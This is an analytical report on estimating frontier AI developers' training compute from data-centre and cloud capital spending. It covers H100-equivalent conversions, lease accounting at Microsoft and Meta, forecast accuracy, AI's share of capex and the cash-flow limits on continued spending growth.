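# Nowcasting frontier AI training compute from data-centre and cloud capital spending

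## What is being estimated, and why spending is a clue to it

Training an AI model means running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because few organisations can afford the largest training runs.

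Those organisations are the frontier developers, the companies or divisions that train the most capable general-purpose models. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, now part of SpaceX. They rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders nowcast it. A nowcast is an estimate of a present or very recent quantity that nobody has reported directly, made from other available data. Economists nowcast the current quarter's output before the official statistics appear. They can check their estimates against an official figure within weeks, but there may never be a reported figure to check a nowcast of training compute against.

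Spending is a natural clue because companies record the cost of long-lived assets, such as AI chips and the buildings that house them, as capital expenditure, or capex, in their published accounts. The buying is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, run some of the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, estimates that these five held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Part of the rest belongs to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, the five hyperscalers' capex came to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, but that total also covers ordinary cloud servers, offices and, at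 Amazon, warehouses.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Chips differ in speed, so estimators convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate. ("Dense" excludes a speed-up that some chips get when many of the numbers are zeros.) Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips. Both matter for inference, the work of running a trained model to produce answers, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that includes them.

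H100e measures speed, so it has to be multiplied by running time to give a total like training compute. An H100 peaks at roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP over a year. Real workloads reach only part of that peak.

The broadest quantity is the world's stock of AI chips, and its size depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. Chip sellers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100e were operational at that date if chips start work one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million, which is hard to compare with the other figures without knowing which chips it includes.

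The number of chips a developer owns is a poor guide to the number it can use. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were operational. Much of that served Google's cloud customers or its own products, such as the systems that recommend content. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, with a 90% interval (a range the estimator thinks 90% likely to contain the truth) of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Its estimate for OpenAI, which owns very little hardware and rents nearly everything, is about 1.7 million. Google therefore owns far more chips than OpenAI, but the estimates for Google DeepMind and OpenAI are too close to tell which uses more.

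Research compute is the total computing power a developer uses over a year for experiments and training, rather than for serving users. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Multiplying a year-end chip count by twelve months would overstate the total for a developer that added chips during the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the average over 2025 was about 0.9 million, just over half the year-end figure.

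The FLOP used in a model's final training, meaning the run or runs that produce the released version, is smaller still. Developers use much of their research compute on experiments and abandoned attempts, and earlier work by Epoch AI found that final runs used less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Later models may well have used more, but there has been little evidence on closed models since early 2025.

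### The decline in disclosure

OpenAI used to publish the amount of compute it used to train its models. A table in the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the training compute for eight sizes of the model. The largest took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The table also lists each version's size and the amount of training text, so readers can redo the calculation.

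OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, has a three-paragraph section on data and training that describes data filtering and reinforcement learning in general terms and gives no compute figure. But Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company as saying it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) at a site in Texas. Converting that number into FLOP also requires knowing the chip model, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved.

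Other developers also disclose little about their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model. Only IBM and Writer, neither of them a frontier developer, published the compute of the final run. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute questions. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. The developers whose models probably took the most compute disclosed the least, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies now hide their computing infrastructure because they see it as a competitive advantage. Nine of the 13 did name the company whose hardware they used, so outsiders know whose accounts to read for those nine.

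When a developer doesn't disclose training compute, estimators usually try to work it out from facts about the model. Stanford HAI describes three methods: multiplying hardware by running time, counting operations from the model's design and training data, or, if neither is possible, inferring compute from test scores by comparison with models whose compute is known. Estimates based on spending start instead from facts about companies.

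Forecasters and regulators both want to know how much compute is used to train frontier models. Forecasters use training compute to project how AI will develop; Epoch AI, for example, extrapolated from xAI's Grok 3, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, to around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act places extra systemic-risk duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI has identified 33 public models that it estimates reached that level. A developer can easily check its own model against the threshold using its training records, but a regulator without those records has to estimate. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a much smaller language model, calculates a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from chip-hours and measured speed, and concludes that the systemic-risk duties do not apply.

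Investors, by contrast, can see the spending and want to know what it buys. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put expected hyperscaler capex for the 2026 financial year at more than $690 billion, over 80% higher than the year before.

### From dollars to a training run

The inference is a chain of multiplications and divisions. It starts with the chips that a company, or a group of companies, buys in one quarter:

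chips bought (H100e) = capex × AI share ÷ cost per H100e

Adding up the quarters gives the stock at work:

working chips = all chips bought up to one deployment lag ago − chips since retired

The last step narrows that stock to one developer and then to one model:

final-run FLOP = working chips × developer's share × research share × run's share × FLOP per chip

Each term has a plain meaning.

- Capex is the company's spending on long-lived assets during the quarter.
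- The AI share is the fraction of that spending that pays for AI chips and for the equipment, buildings and power serving them.
- Cost per H100e is the full price of one H100's worth of computing power, including its portion of the building and the power supply.
- The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first day of work in a data centre.
- Retirement removes chips that have failed or that their owners have switched off.
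- The developer's share is the fraction of the working chips available to one frontier developer, whoever owns them.
- The research share is the fraction of the developer's computing power that goes to experiments and training.
- The run's share is the fraction of research compute that goes into one final training run.
- FLOP per chip is an H100's peak speed, times the seconds in the period, times the fraction of the peak that the work achieves.

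The calculation gives each of the four quantities described earlier in turn. If the capex figure covers every buyer, the working chips are the world's stock. Multiplying that stock by a developer's share gives the chips the developer can use. Applying the research share and the FLOP per chip gives its research compute, and applying the run's share then gives the compute for the final run. An estimate based only on the five hyperscalers' accounts needs an allowance for the other 29% or so of the world's AI computing power.

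Because the factors in the chain are multiplied together, a proportional error in any of them produces the same proportional error in the final estimate. If an estimator assumes that 75% of capex goes to AI when the true share is 60%, the count of chips bought comes out 25% too high, and so does every later number. Non-AI spending affects the estimate only through this share. The assumed lag can matter as much. In Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, increasing the lag from one quarter to two reduces the operational stock by 25%, from 16 million to 12 million H100e.

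### Three other places to join the chain

An estimator can skip the early steps by starting from chip sellers' revenue, which leads directly to the number of chips sold, with no need to separate spending on servers from spending on warehouses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a count of this kind for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and the press. The count still involves guesswork because the companies do not consistently disclose exact sales, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, though Nvidia has been the most informative. This method also estimates only the world's total stock of chips and does not show who uses them.

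Electrical power enters the estimate at a later stage. Chips of a given type draw a known amount of power, so a developer's power capacity can be converted into a chip count if the mix of chips can be estimated. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million H100e is based on the 1.9-gigawatt figure and assumes that OpenAI meant IT power, the power drawn by the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the power for the whole facility, including cooling, the estimate falls by up to 30%.

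The remaining way to estimate compute is from a developer's cloud bill. Dividing the bill by the price of renting one chip for an hour gives chip-hours. *EngGPT2* provides a small-scale example. About 250,000 GPU-hours at €2 an hour make a training cost of €500,000, so someone who knew only the cost and the price could recover the hours. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending at $16 billion in 2025, and with plausible rental prices Epoch AI reached a chip count broadly similar to the one from power. This agreement is some evidence for the count, but less than it seems, because Epoch chose the IT-power reading partly because it fit the estimate from rental prices.

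Power figures and cloud bills are more direct evidence of training compute than capex is, but they exist for only a few developers and come out irregularly, some through leaks. Capex figures cover the owners of most of the world's AI chips and appear on a fixed timetable.

### How old the figures are

Company accounts are slow to appear, however. Listed companies in the United States report quarterly, and the large ones have 40 days to file after a quarter ends, or 60 days after a financial year ends. In early December 2026, the latest filings from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta therefore cover the period up to the end of September. Oracle's quarters do not match the calendar (its latest results end in August), so Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

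Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' cash capex grew about 70% a year between spring 2023 and early 2026. If that pace has continued, the average rate of spending from July to September, which approximates the rate in mid-August, is about 15% below the rate in early December. Estimators account for the difference by extending the trend or by using guidance, the companies' own forecasts of what they will spend.

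The deployment lag makes the reporting delay matter less when counting working chips. If chips take a quarter to install, those running at the end of December were sold by the end of September, and the accounts for that period are already public. This benefit may be shrinking, as CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by the end of that year.

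## Reading capital spending from company accounts

Estimating a training run's compute from spending starts with capex, which companies publish every quarter. These figures are less reliable than they look. The five hyperscalers define capex differently when they talk to investors, and in July 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by about $15 billion without planning to build any less.

### What a quarterly filing contains

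The simplest measure of capital spending in a company's quarterly and annual filings (10-Qs and 10-Ks) is the cash paid for property and equipment. It covers servers, networking gear, land, buildings and power equipment, along with many things unrelated to computing. The company records the spending when it pays, which may be before or after the equipment arrives.

Cash payments leave out most of what a company obtains through new leases. A company that leases a data centre for most of the building's life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it. Accounting rules therefore treat this kind of lease, called a finance lease, much like a purchase. The company records the right to use the building as an asset on its balance sheet and the future payments as a debt. Little cash is paid at the start, so new finance leases have their own line in the filing. Microsoft (2026)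 said on its April earnings call that it records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins. This makes its capex uneven, because a few large sites can raise the total for a single quarter.

An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. The company spreads the cost over the life of the lease as a running expense, and none of it counts as capex.

Equipment can also arrive before the company pays for it, so companies disclose in their filings how much property they have acquired but not yet paid for. Amazon had more than $10 billion of such property at the end of 2025, according to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review on investor Charles Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics. Microsoft counts equipment towards capex when it arrives, so its figures give some idea of how much the timing matters. Between January and March 2026, it paid $30.9 billion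 in cash and began finance leases worth $4.7 billion. These total $35.6 billion, but Microsoft reported capex of $31.9 billion because some of the cash was for equipment that arrived in other quarters. When the next two quarters are included, the gap narrows to about 5% over nine months (Microsoft, 2026; *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

The notes to the accounts list a company's property at its original cost, before depreciation, in broad categories such as land, buildings and computer equipment. The change in a category over a year is roughly the cost of the assets the company acquired minus the original cost of those it sold or scrapped. This helps to separate servers from buildings, but not AI servers from ordinary ones. Companies may also put unfinished projects in a separate category, so some equipment is counted as computer equipment only once it is ready for use.

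### A common measure for five companies

Epoch AI avoids the differing definitions of capital spending by working from company filings. US companies have to attach standard machine-readable tags to the numbers they file, and Epoch uses these tags to add each hyperscaler's cash payments for property and equipment to the value of its new finance leases.

The companies' own capex figures cannot simply be added together, because each company defines capex differently. Microsoft's figure includes new finance leases and equipment it has not yet paid for. Meta's includes the principal it repays on existing finance leases but not the value of new ones, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash. Adding Meta's repayments to a series like Epoch's would count the same leased assets twice, once when the lease began and again as Meta paid it off.

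Leases are the less reliable part of Epoch's series because Meta and Oracle do not use the standard tag for new finance leases. Epoch infers the amounts from the leased assets on their balance sheets and warns that it may be missing some.

Epoch fitted an exponential trend to the quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025. Spending grew by 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. That interval reflects the scatter of the quarterly totals around the trend and doesn't account for leases the totals missed. But leases seem to make little difference to the growth rate, since Epoch's fit to cash spending alone gives about 70%. They matter more for the level of spending, at least at Microsoft, where they made up about a quarter of capex in 2025.

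Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital spending would rise from nearly $500 billion in 2025 to $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Company statements and analysts' projections at the time pointed to slower growth.

The companies have since raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion for July to September 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. They spent more than $515 billion from January to September, and their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion. The full-year total would match Epoch's trend value if Oracle, which Fitzgerald leaves out, spent $30–50 billion. A total on Epoch's definition would probably be somewhat higher, because Amazon and Alphabet forecast only their cash spending. Spending in 2026 therefore looks likely to end close to the trend or a little above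 it.

Published totals differ even for the same companies and the same quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, gives $207 billion for July to September, $3 billion less than Fitzgerald's total. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon, whose spending is $75.8 billion in the Finance.ua article and $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases. A 1.5% error is negligible for a nowcast, but including finance leases matters more for a company that leases heavily.

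### How Microsoft's capex fell without a cut in building

In April 2026 Microsoft said it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. On July 29 its finance chief, Amy Hood, lowered this to about $175 billion. According to Microsoft's transcript of the call, she said the company was extending the estimated useful life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, so more of its future data-centre leases would be operating leases, which it does not count as capex. Apart from this effect, she said, its investment expectations for the year had not changed.

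The assumed life of a building affects whether US accounting rules class its lease as a finance lease or an operating lease. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean 75%. If a new data centre has a life of 15 years, a lease of just over 11 years meets this test. If the life is 25 years, the lease has to run for almost 19. So a 15-year lease that began in June 2026 could be a finance lease, while an identical one that began in July could be an operating lease, provided it met none of the other tests, such as the one that compares the payments with the value of the building.

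A drop from $190 billion to $175 billion is about 8%, but the change applied only from July. Microsoft had already reported $72.9 billion for the first half of the year, so its April forecast left about $117 billion for the second half and its July forecast about $102 billion. Someone who took the new figure at face value would have concluded that Microsoft had cut its plans for those six months by 13%.

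Microsoft cut its forecast again in October, to about $170 billion, this time because of delivery delays. It reported capex of $45.2 billion for July to September, after forecasting more than $50 billion. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* quotes Microsoft's head of investor relations, who attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Of the $20 billion Microsoft cut from its forecast between April and October, about $15 billion was therefore due to accounting and $5 billion to delays.

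An estimator can correct for the accounting change in 2026 by adding back the $15 billion, but this gets harder in later years, when there is no forecast on the old basis for comparison. Switching to cash spending avoids the break in the series but also excludes the remaining finance leases. Microsoft says its recent finance leases were mainly for large data-centre sites, so the change probably had little effect on its reported chip spending. Applying an old chips-to-capex ratio to the new, smaller figure would therefore underestimate chip spending.

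### What the totals miss, and what they count twice

Epoch's series leaves out operating leases because companies report them in less detail, and Epoch acknowledges that this understates what hyperscalers invest in capacity. Microsoft's change will make the omission larger. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* reports that at the end of June Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, many of which may never enter its capex.

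Other companies are building some of this capacity and supplying the chips. Barchart's *Microsoft's Data Center Leases Crossed $100 Billion In Q4* suggests, based partly on guesswork from public records, that the leases include a site in Portugal where the neocloud Nscale plans to install more than 66,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft from late 2027. Nscale is not a hyperscaler, so a five-company total would miss its purchases.

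The largest omission may be SpaceX, xAI's owner. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, about an eighth of the four largest spenders' combined plans. Some of that presumably goes on rockets and satellites. For 2027 it has planned $278 billion for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. A nowcast of xAI's compute cannot start from the hyperscalers' accounts, and a nowcast of the world total that relies on them will fall further short if SpaceX carries out these plans.

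Including more companies improves the estimate of total spending but seems to matter less for the growth rate. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) tracks 20 cloud and internet companies. Their capex reached $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up 72% from a year earlier, the same rate as Epoch's fit for five companies. However, that comparison predates SpaceX's plans, and totals from different sources often cover different companies because "hyperscaler" is loosely defined.

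Building data centres through jointly owned companies also keeps some of the spending out of reported capex. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. The other investors' 80%, about $33 billion, is not in Meta's capex, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's own 20% is. According to Platformonomics, Meta treats its payments for using the Louisiana data centres as an operating expense, so most of their construction cost would never appear in its capex.

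Double counting arises when both the owner of equipment and the company renting it record it as capex. For example, a neocloud that buys chips and leases them to Microsoft records the purchase as capex. If Microsoft treats the contract as a finance lease, it adds the value of the same chips to its own capex. Microsoft's figure must include at least some capacity rented this way, because late deliveries by other companies reduced it in October. Whether a total misses the equipment or counts it twice depends on the type of lease and on which companies the total covers.

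| How a hyperscaler obtains capacity | Total for five hyperscalers | Total that adds neoclouds |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it | Counted once | Counted once |
| Operating lease from a neocloud | Missed | Counted once |
| Finance lease from a neocloud | Counted once | May count twice |
| Operating lease from another hyperscaler | Counted once | Counted once |
| Finance lease from another hyperscaler | May count twice | May count twice |

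The cleanest way to estimate a world total is to count equipment buyers' cash spending and ignore leases, as long as the list of buyers is complete. An estimate of the capacity available to one company should include both kinds of lease. Epoch's series falls somewhere between these two measures.

Capex also excludes chips that a hyperscaler makes for sale, because they are inventory. Alphabet's cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, for example, included spending on inventory for sales of its TPU systems. These chips enter a capex total only when the customer buys them, and only if the total includes that customer.

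### How good company forecasts have been

Estimators need forecasts to cover the months since the last filing. Forecasts of annual capex made at the start of the year have been too low three years running.

In early 2024 Meta forecast capex of $30–37 billion for the year, and it spent about $39 billion. In January 2025 it forecast $60–65 billion for the year and went on to spend $72.2 billion. Alphabet first forecast about $75 billion for 2025 and spent $91.5 billion. Microsoft does not give an early forecast for the calendar year, but in late 2024 it told investors that its capex growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later, according to Platformonomics.

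Stock analysts did worse at forecasting capital spending. Goldman Sachs noted in late 2025 that consensus forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but that actual growth was above 50% each time. According to Platformonomics' figures, capital spending by the four largest spenders rose 66%, from $251 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025.

Fitzgerald's record of the forecasts for 2026 has a similar pattern (in billions of dollars):

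| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined forecast by 11% between January and October, measured from the middle of each range. Alphabet raised its forecast in steps. CFO Dive reports that its range before the July increase was $180–190 billion, which was already above the January figure. Microsoft's numbers for July and October are on the new accounting basis, and the total would be about $15 billion higher on the old one. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft's April forecast of $190 billion included about $25 billion for higher component prices.

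Spending for the year could still exceed the October total. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon had spent nearly $180 billion by the end of September, including finance leases. To meet its full-year forecast of $220 billion in cash spending, Amazon would have to cut quarterly spending from more than $75 billion to about $40–50 billion. It may have paid for a lot of equipment early, but it seems at least as likely to exceed the forecast.

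Recent single-quarter forecasts have instead been too high, at least for Microsoft. Analysts expected capex of $42.4 billion for April to June 2026, and Microsoft reported $41 billion. For July to September, they expected $56 billion before the accounting change. They had cut this to $50.7 billion by the time of the results, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*, but the reported figure was still 11% lower.

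Two quarters at one company are weak evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Companies have repeatedly decided to buy more than they planned, which raises the annual total, while late deliveries reduce spending in particular quarters. The delays matter more for a nowcast made in December, because the forecasts already include most of the year's decisions.

### Cash as a limit on the trend

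Capex cannot grow by 70% a year indefinitely unless its funding grows too. Most of that funding has come from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow was growing by only about 23% a year. If both trends continued, cash capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving the group with no free cash flow (operating cash flow minus cash capex).

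The crossover came roughly when expected. In that quarter, according to the Financial Times, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about −$45 billion, while Microsoft's was $18.6 billion. Epoch's trends put Alphabet's crossover in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, so both went negative sooner than expected. A single quarter can be unrepresentative, and Alphabet's included a European Commission fine and inventory for its chip sales. Over the preceding twelve months, the four companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier.

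Companies can keep spending after their free cash flow runs out. All five were still profitable in Epoch's analysis, and they can borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports a Bank of America forecast that hyperscaler capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, with free cash flow of about −$163 billion. If that forecast covers the same five companies, it implies growth of roughly 50% from Epoch's trend value for 2026, which is still very fast but clearly slower than 70%. Oracle's capex overtook its operating cash flow before the others' did. The company expects its spending to peak in this financial year and the next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

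Extending the capex trend by a quarter or two, as a nowcast requires, is probably still reasonable. But a company that is short of cash has more reason to rent capacity, or to share the cost of a site with outside investors, as Meta has done. Reported capex could then slow even if data centres are still being built at the same pace.

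## Separating AI spending from other cloud and company spending

The next term in the chain is the AI share of capex. Hyperscalers regularly tell investors that AI is driving the growth in their spending but, as Epoch AI points out, they do not report the exact share that goes to AI infrastructure. Two published estimates for the five hyperscalers put it at about 75% and 81% in 2026. Neither comes with much detail, so it helps to check what share the companies' own figures support.

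### What else the money buys

Cloud companies still invest in the large businesses they had before the AI boom. They buy storage and ordinary servers to host customers' websites, databases and files. These servers run on general-purpose processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. Some add capacity, while others only replace old machines. The companies also pay for offices and for the networks that link their data centres.

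Amazon has the largest spending outside computing because it also runs warehouses and a delivery fleet. Its planned $220 billion for 2026 includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. But Amazon also publishes an unusually useful breakdown. Once a year, it divides its additions to property and equipment between its cloud business, AWS, and the rest of the company (in billions of dollars):

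| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24.8 | 53.3 | 96.5 |
| North American and international retail | 21.7 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
| Corporate | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 48.3 | 85.8 | 142.4 |
| AWS share | 51% | 62% | 68% |

Platformonomics gives AWS a higher share for 2025, 72%, because it divides the same $96.5 billion by a smaller total that leaves out equipment Amazon had received but not yet paid for. The AWS figure includes such equipment, so 68% is the better comparison. Platformonomics also says the most common error in reading Amazon's accounts is to treat all of the company's capex as AWS's, which it says wrongly counts almost $40 billion as data-centre spending. The error is nearly $46 billion on the table's figures.

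AWS's 68% share is too high as an estimate of Amazon's AI share in 2025, because AWS rents out a great deal of ordinary computing and storage. Amazon also allocates shared servers to its segments according to use, so the retail figures include some of the machines behind its online shops, and presumably some that run its AI shopping assistant. Leaving out those AI machines makes the estimate too low, but this effect is probably much smaller, so Amazon's AI share was probably below 68%.

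Amazon's description of its spending gives only a rough idea of how much goes to AI. Amazon attributed a $50.7 billion rise in its 2025 purchases of property and equipment "primarily" to AI, and Amazon (2026) used the same word for a $94.8 billion rise in the year to September 2026. Both statements cover only the increase, and "primarily" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. In 2025, about 24% of the increase in Amazon's property additions came from outside AWS.

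Replacement spending is harder to find in the accounts. A company with a stable fleet of servers has to replace about a sixth of them each year if they last six years, and a fifth if they last five. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five in January 2025, because of the pace of development in AI. Companies don't always retire equipment when its accounting life ends, but if Amazon does, it will spend about 20% more a year replacing that part of its fleet. According to Platformonomics, Google kept capex flat for a few years and skipped its usual round of replacements before its spending jumped in 2024, so some of that jump may have been overdue replacement.

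### Subtracting the old trend

The simplest way to estimate the AI share is to assume that other spending followed its earlier trend and attribute everything above that trend to AI. Epoch AI applied this method to national statistics, projecting the 2015–2022 trend in US business spending on computers and related equipment as a share of GDP and counting spending above it as AI. The growth in computer spending since mid-2023 closely matched both net US imports of GPUs and the growth in Nvidia's sales to US customers, which gives the method some support. Epoch did not subtract a trend from data-centre construction, so its total still includes ordinary cloud buildings.

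The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* used a trend starting in 2011 and counted data-centre construction and communications equipment as part of the spending. It found that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2–0.3% larger than it would have been if this spending had stayed on trend. It also argued that the official statistics probably miss part of the five hyperscalers' investment, which would make the true effect larger.

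The same subtraction is possible with company accounts. Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, a note from the credit research firm CreditSights, put the five companies' capex at about $256 billion in 2024, up 63%, and $443 billion in 2025. Their figures imply about $157 billion in 2023. In February they raised their projection for 2026 to about $750 billion, in Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*. If all of the 2023 spending was non-AI, the AI share in later years depends only on how fast that spending has grown since:

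| Assumed growth of non-AI spending | AI share, 2025 | AI share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 79% |
| 10% a year | 57% | 72% |
| 20% a year | 49% | 64% |

These shares are probably too low, because some of the 2023 spending was already for AI. But they could be too high if ordinary cloud spending has grown faster than the assumed rate, because the calculation counts the excess as AI spending. The result also depends on the starting point. The Overshoot notes that warehouse construction surged during the pandemic and then returned to normal, so a trend fitted to Amazon's spending in those years would predict more warehouses than Amazon built. And if companies have cut ordinary spending to make room for AI, as Epoch suggests they may have, a trend based on past spending won't capture the cut.

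### Microsoft's split by length of life

Microsoft tells investors each quarter roughly how much of its capex went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and how much on long-lived assets such as data-centre buildings. BTW Media reports that short-lived assets made up about two-thirds of the $41 billion Microsoft spent from April to June 2026. Their share was about 75% in the next quarter, up from half in the same quarter of 2025, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

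The figure for short-lived assets can't be read as AI's share of spending, because it includes processors for ordinary servers, which makes it too high, and leaves out the buildings and power equipment that serve AI chips, which makes it too low. There is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The split also depends on how Microsoft obtains its buildings. In the April to June quarter, $5.6 billion of its capex was finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites. Without those leases, short-lived assets would have made up about 77% of capex instead of 67%, even if Microsoft had bought the same chips. From July, Microsoft assumed longer lives for its buildings, which moved more of its new leases out of capex. Late deliveries by other companies also reduced the quarter's total. The rise to 75% may therefore have had little to do with what Microsoft was buying.

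Microsoft's capex was $34.9 billion in July to September 2025 and $45.2 billion a year later, according to CNA. Short-lived assets made up half of the first figure, about $17 billion, and three-quarters of the second, about $34 billion, so spending on them roughly doubled while total capex rose 30%. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that the latest figure includes higher memory and storage costs, so some of the increase was inflation.

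### What Microsoft added to its assets

The gross assets on Microsoft's balance sheet, meaning its property at original cost, grow by what the company acquires minus what it retires. If a company scraps an old server and buys a similar one at a similar price, the two cancel out. Growth in gross assets therefore leaves out most replacement spending, which is why Epoch AI considers it a closer guide to AI-driven building than total capex. Epoch calculated that Microsoft's gross assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025. Servers, networking equipment and internal software accounted for 57% of the growth, or about $39 billion, and buildings for 39%, or about $27 billion.

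The 57% understates how much of Microsoft's buying was IT equipment. Servers wear out sooner than buildings, so most of what Microsoft retired was probably servers, and subtracting retirements mainly lowers the IT equipment figure. Epoch's reconciliation with Microsoft's capex implies retirements of about $13 billion over the six months. If all of that was IT equipment, Microsoft's additions came to about $81 billion, of which 64% was IT equipment. Microsoft said that short-lived assets made up half of its spending in the first of those quarters and about two-thirds in the second, which suggests a similar share.

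The $13 billion also gives a rough estimate of replacement spending, which would be about 16% of additions if Microsoft replaced everything it retired at the original price. The estimate is rough because the $13 billion is what remains after other adjustments, so it includes any errors in them, and because new servers may cost more or less than the ones they replace. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, so much of what it retired in late 2025 probably dated from around 2019, before the AI boom. Microsoft listed replacing old equipment as one reason for its capex in the quarters Epoch examined.

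This method still cannot separate AI servers from additional ordinary ones. It is also hard to extend to other companies because only Microsoft and Meta publish these categories every quarter, and Microsoft began doing so only in the financial year that started in July 2025.

### Nvidia purchases as a floor

A more direct approach is to estimate how much a company paid for AI chips and divide by its capex. Epoch AI did this for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. It started with analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, about 19% for Microsoft and 9.5% for Meta. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch assumed that hyperscalers bought only these products from Nvidia, so it put the two companies' shares of data-centre revenue at about 21% and 11%. By this estimate, AI chips' share of each company's capex rose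 quickly during 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024.

This ratio is a lower bound on the AI share because it excludes the companies' own chips and AI chips from AMD, whose largest customers are Meta and Microsoft. It also excludes buildings and power equipment. If each dollar paid to Nvidia required another dollar of such spending, a ratio of 30% would mean an AI share of 60%.

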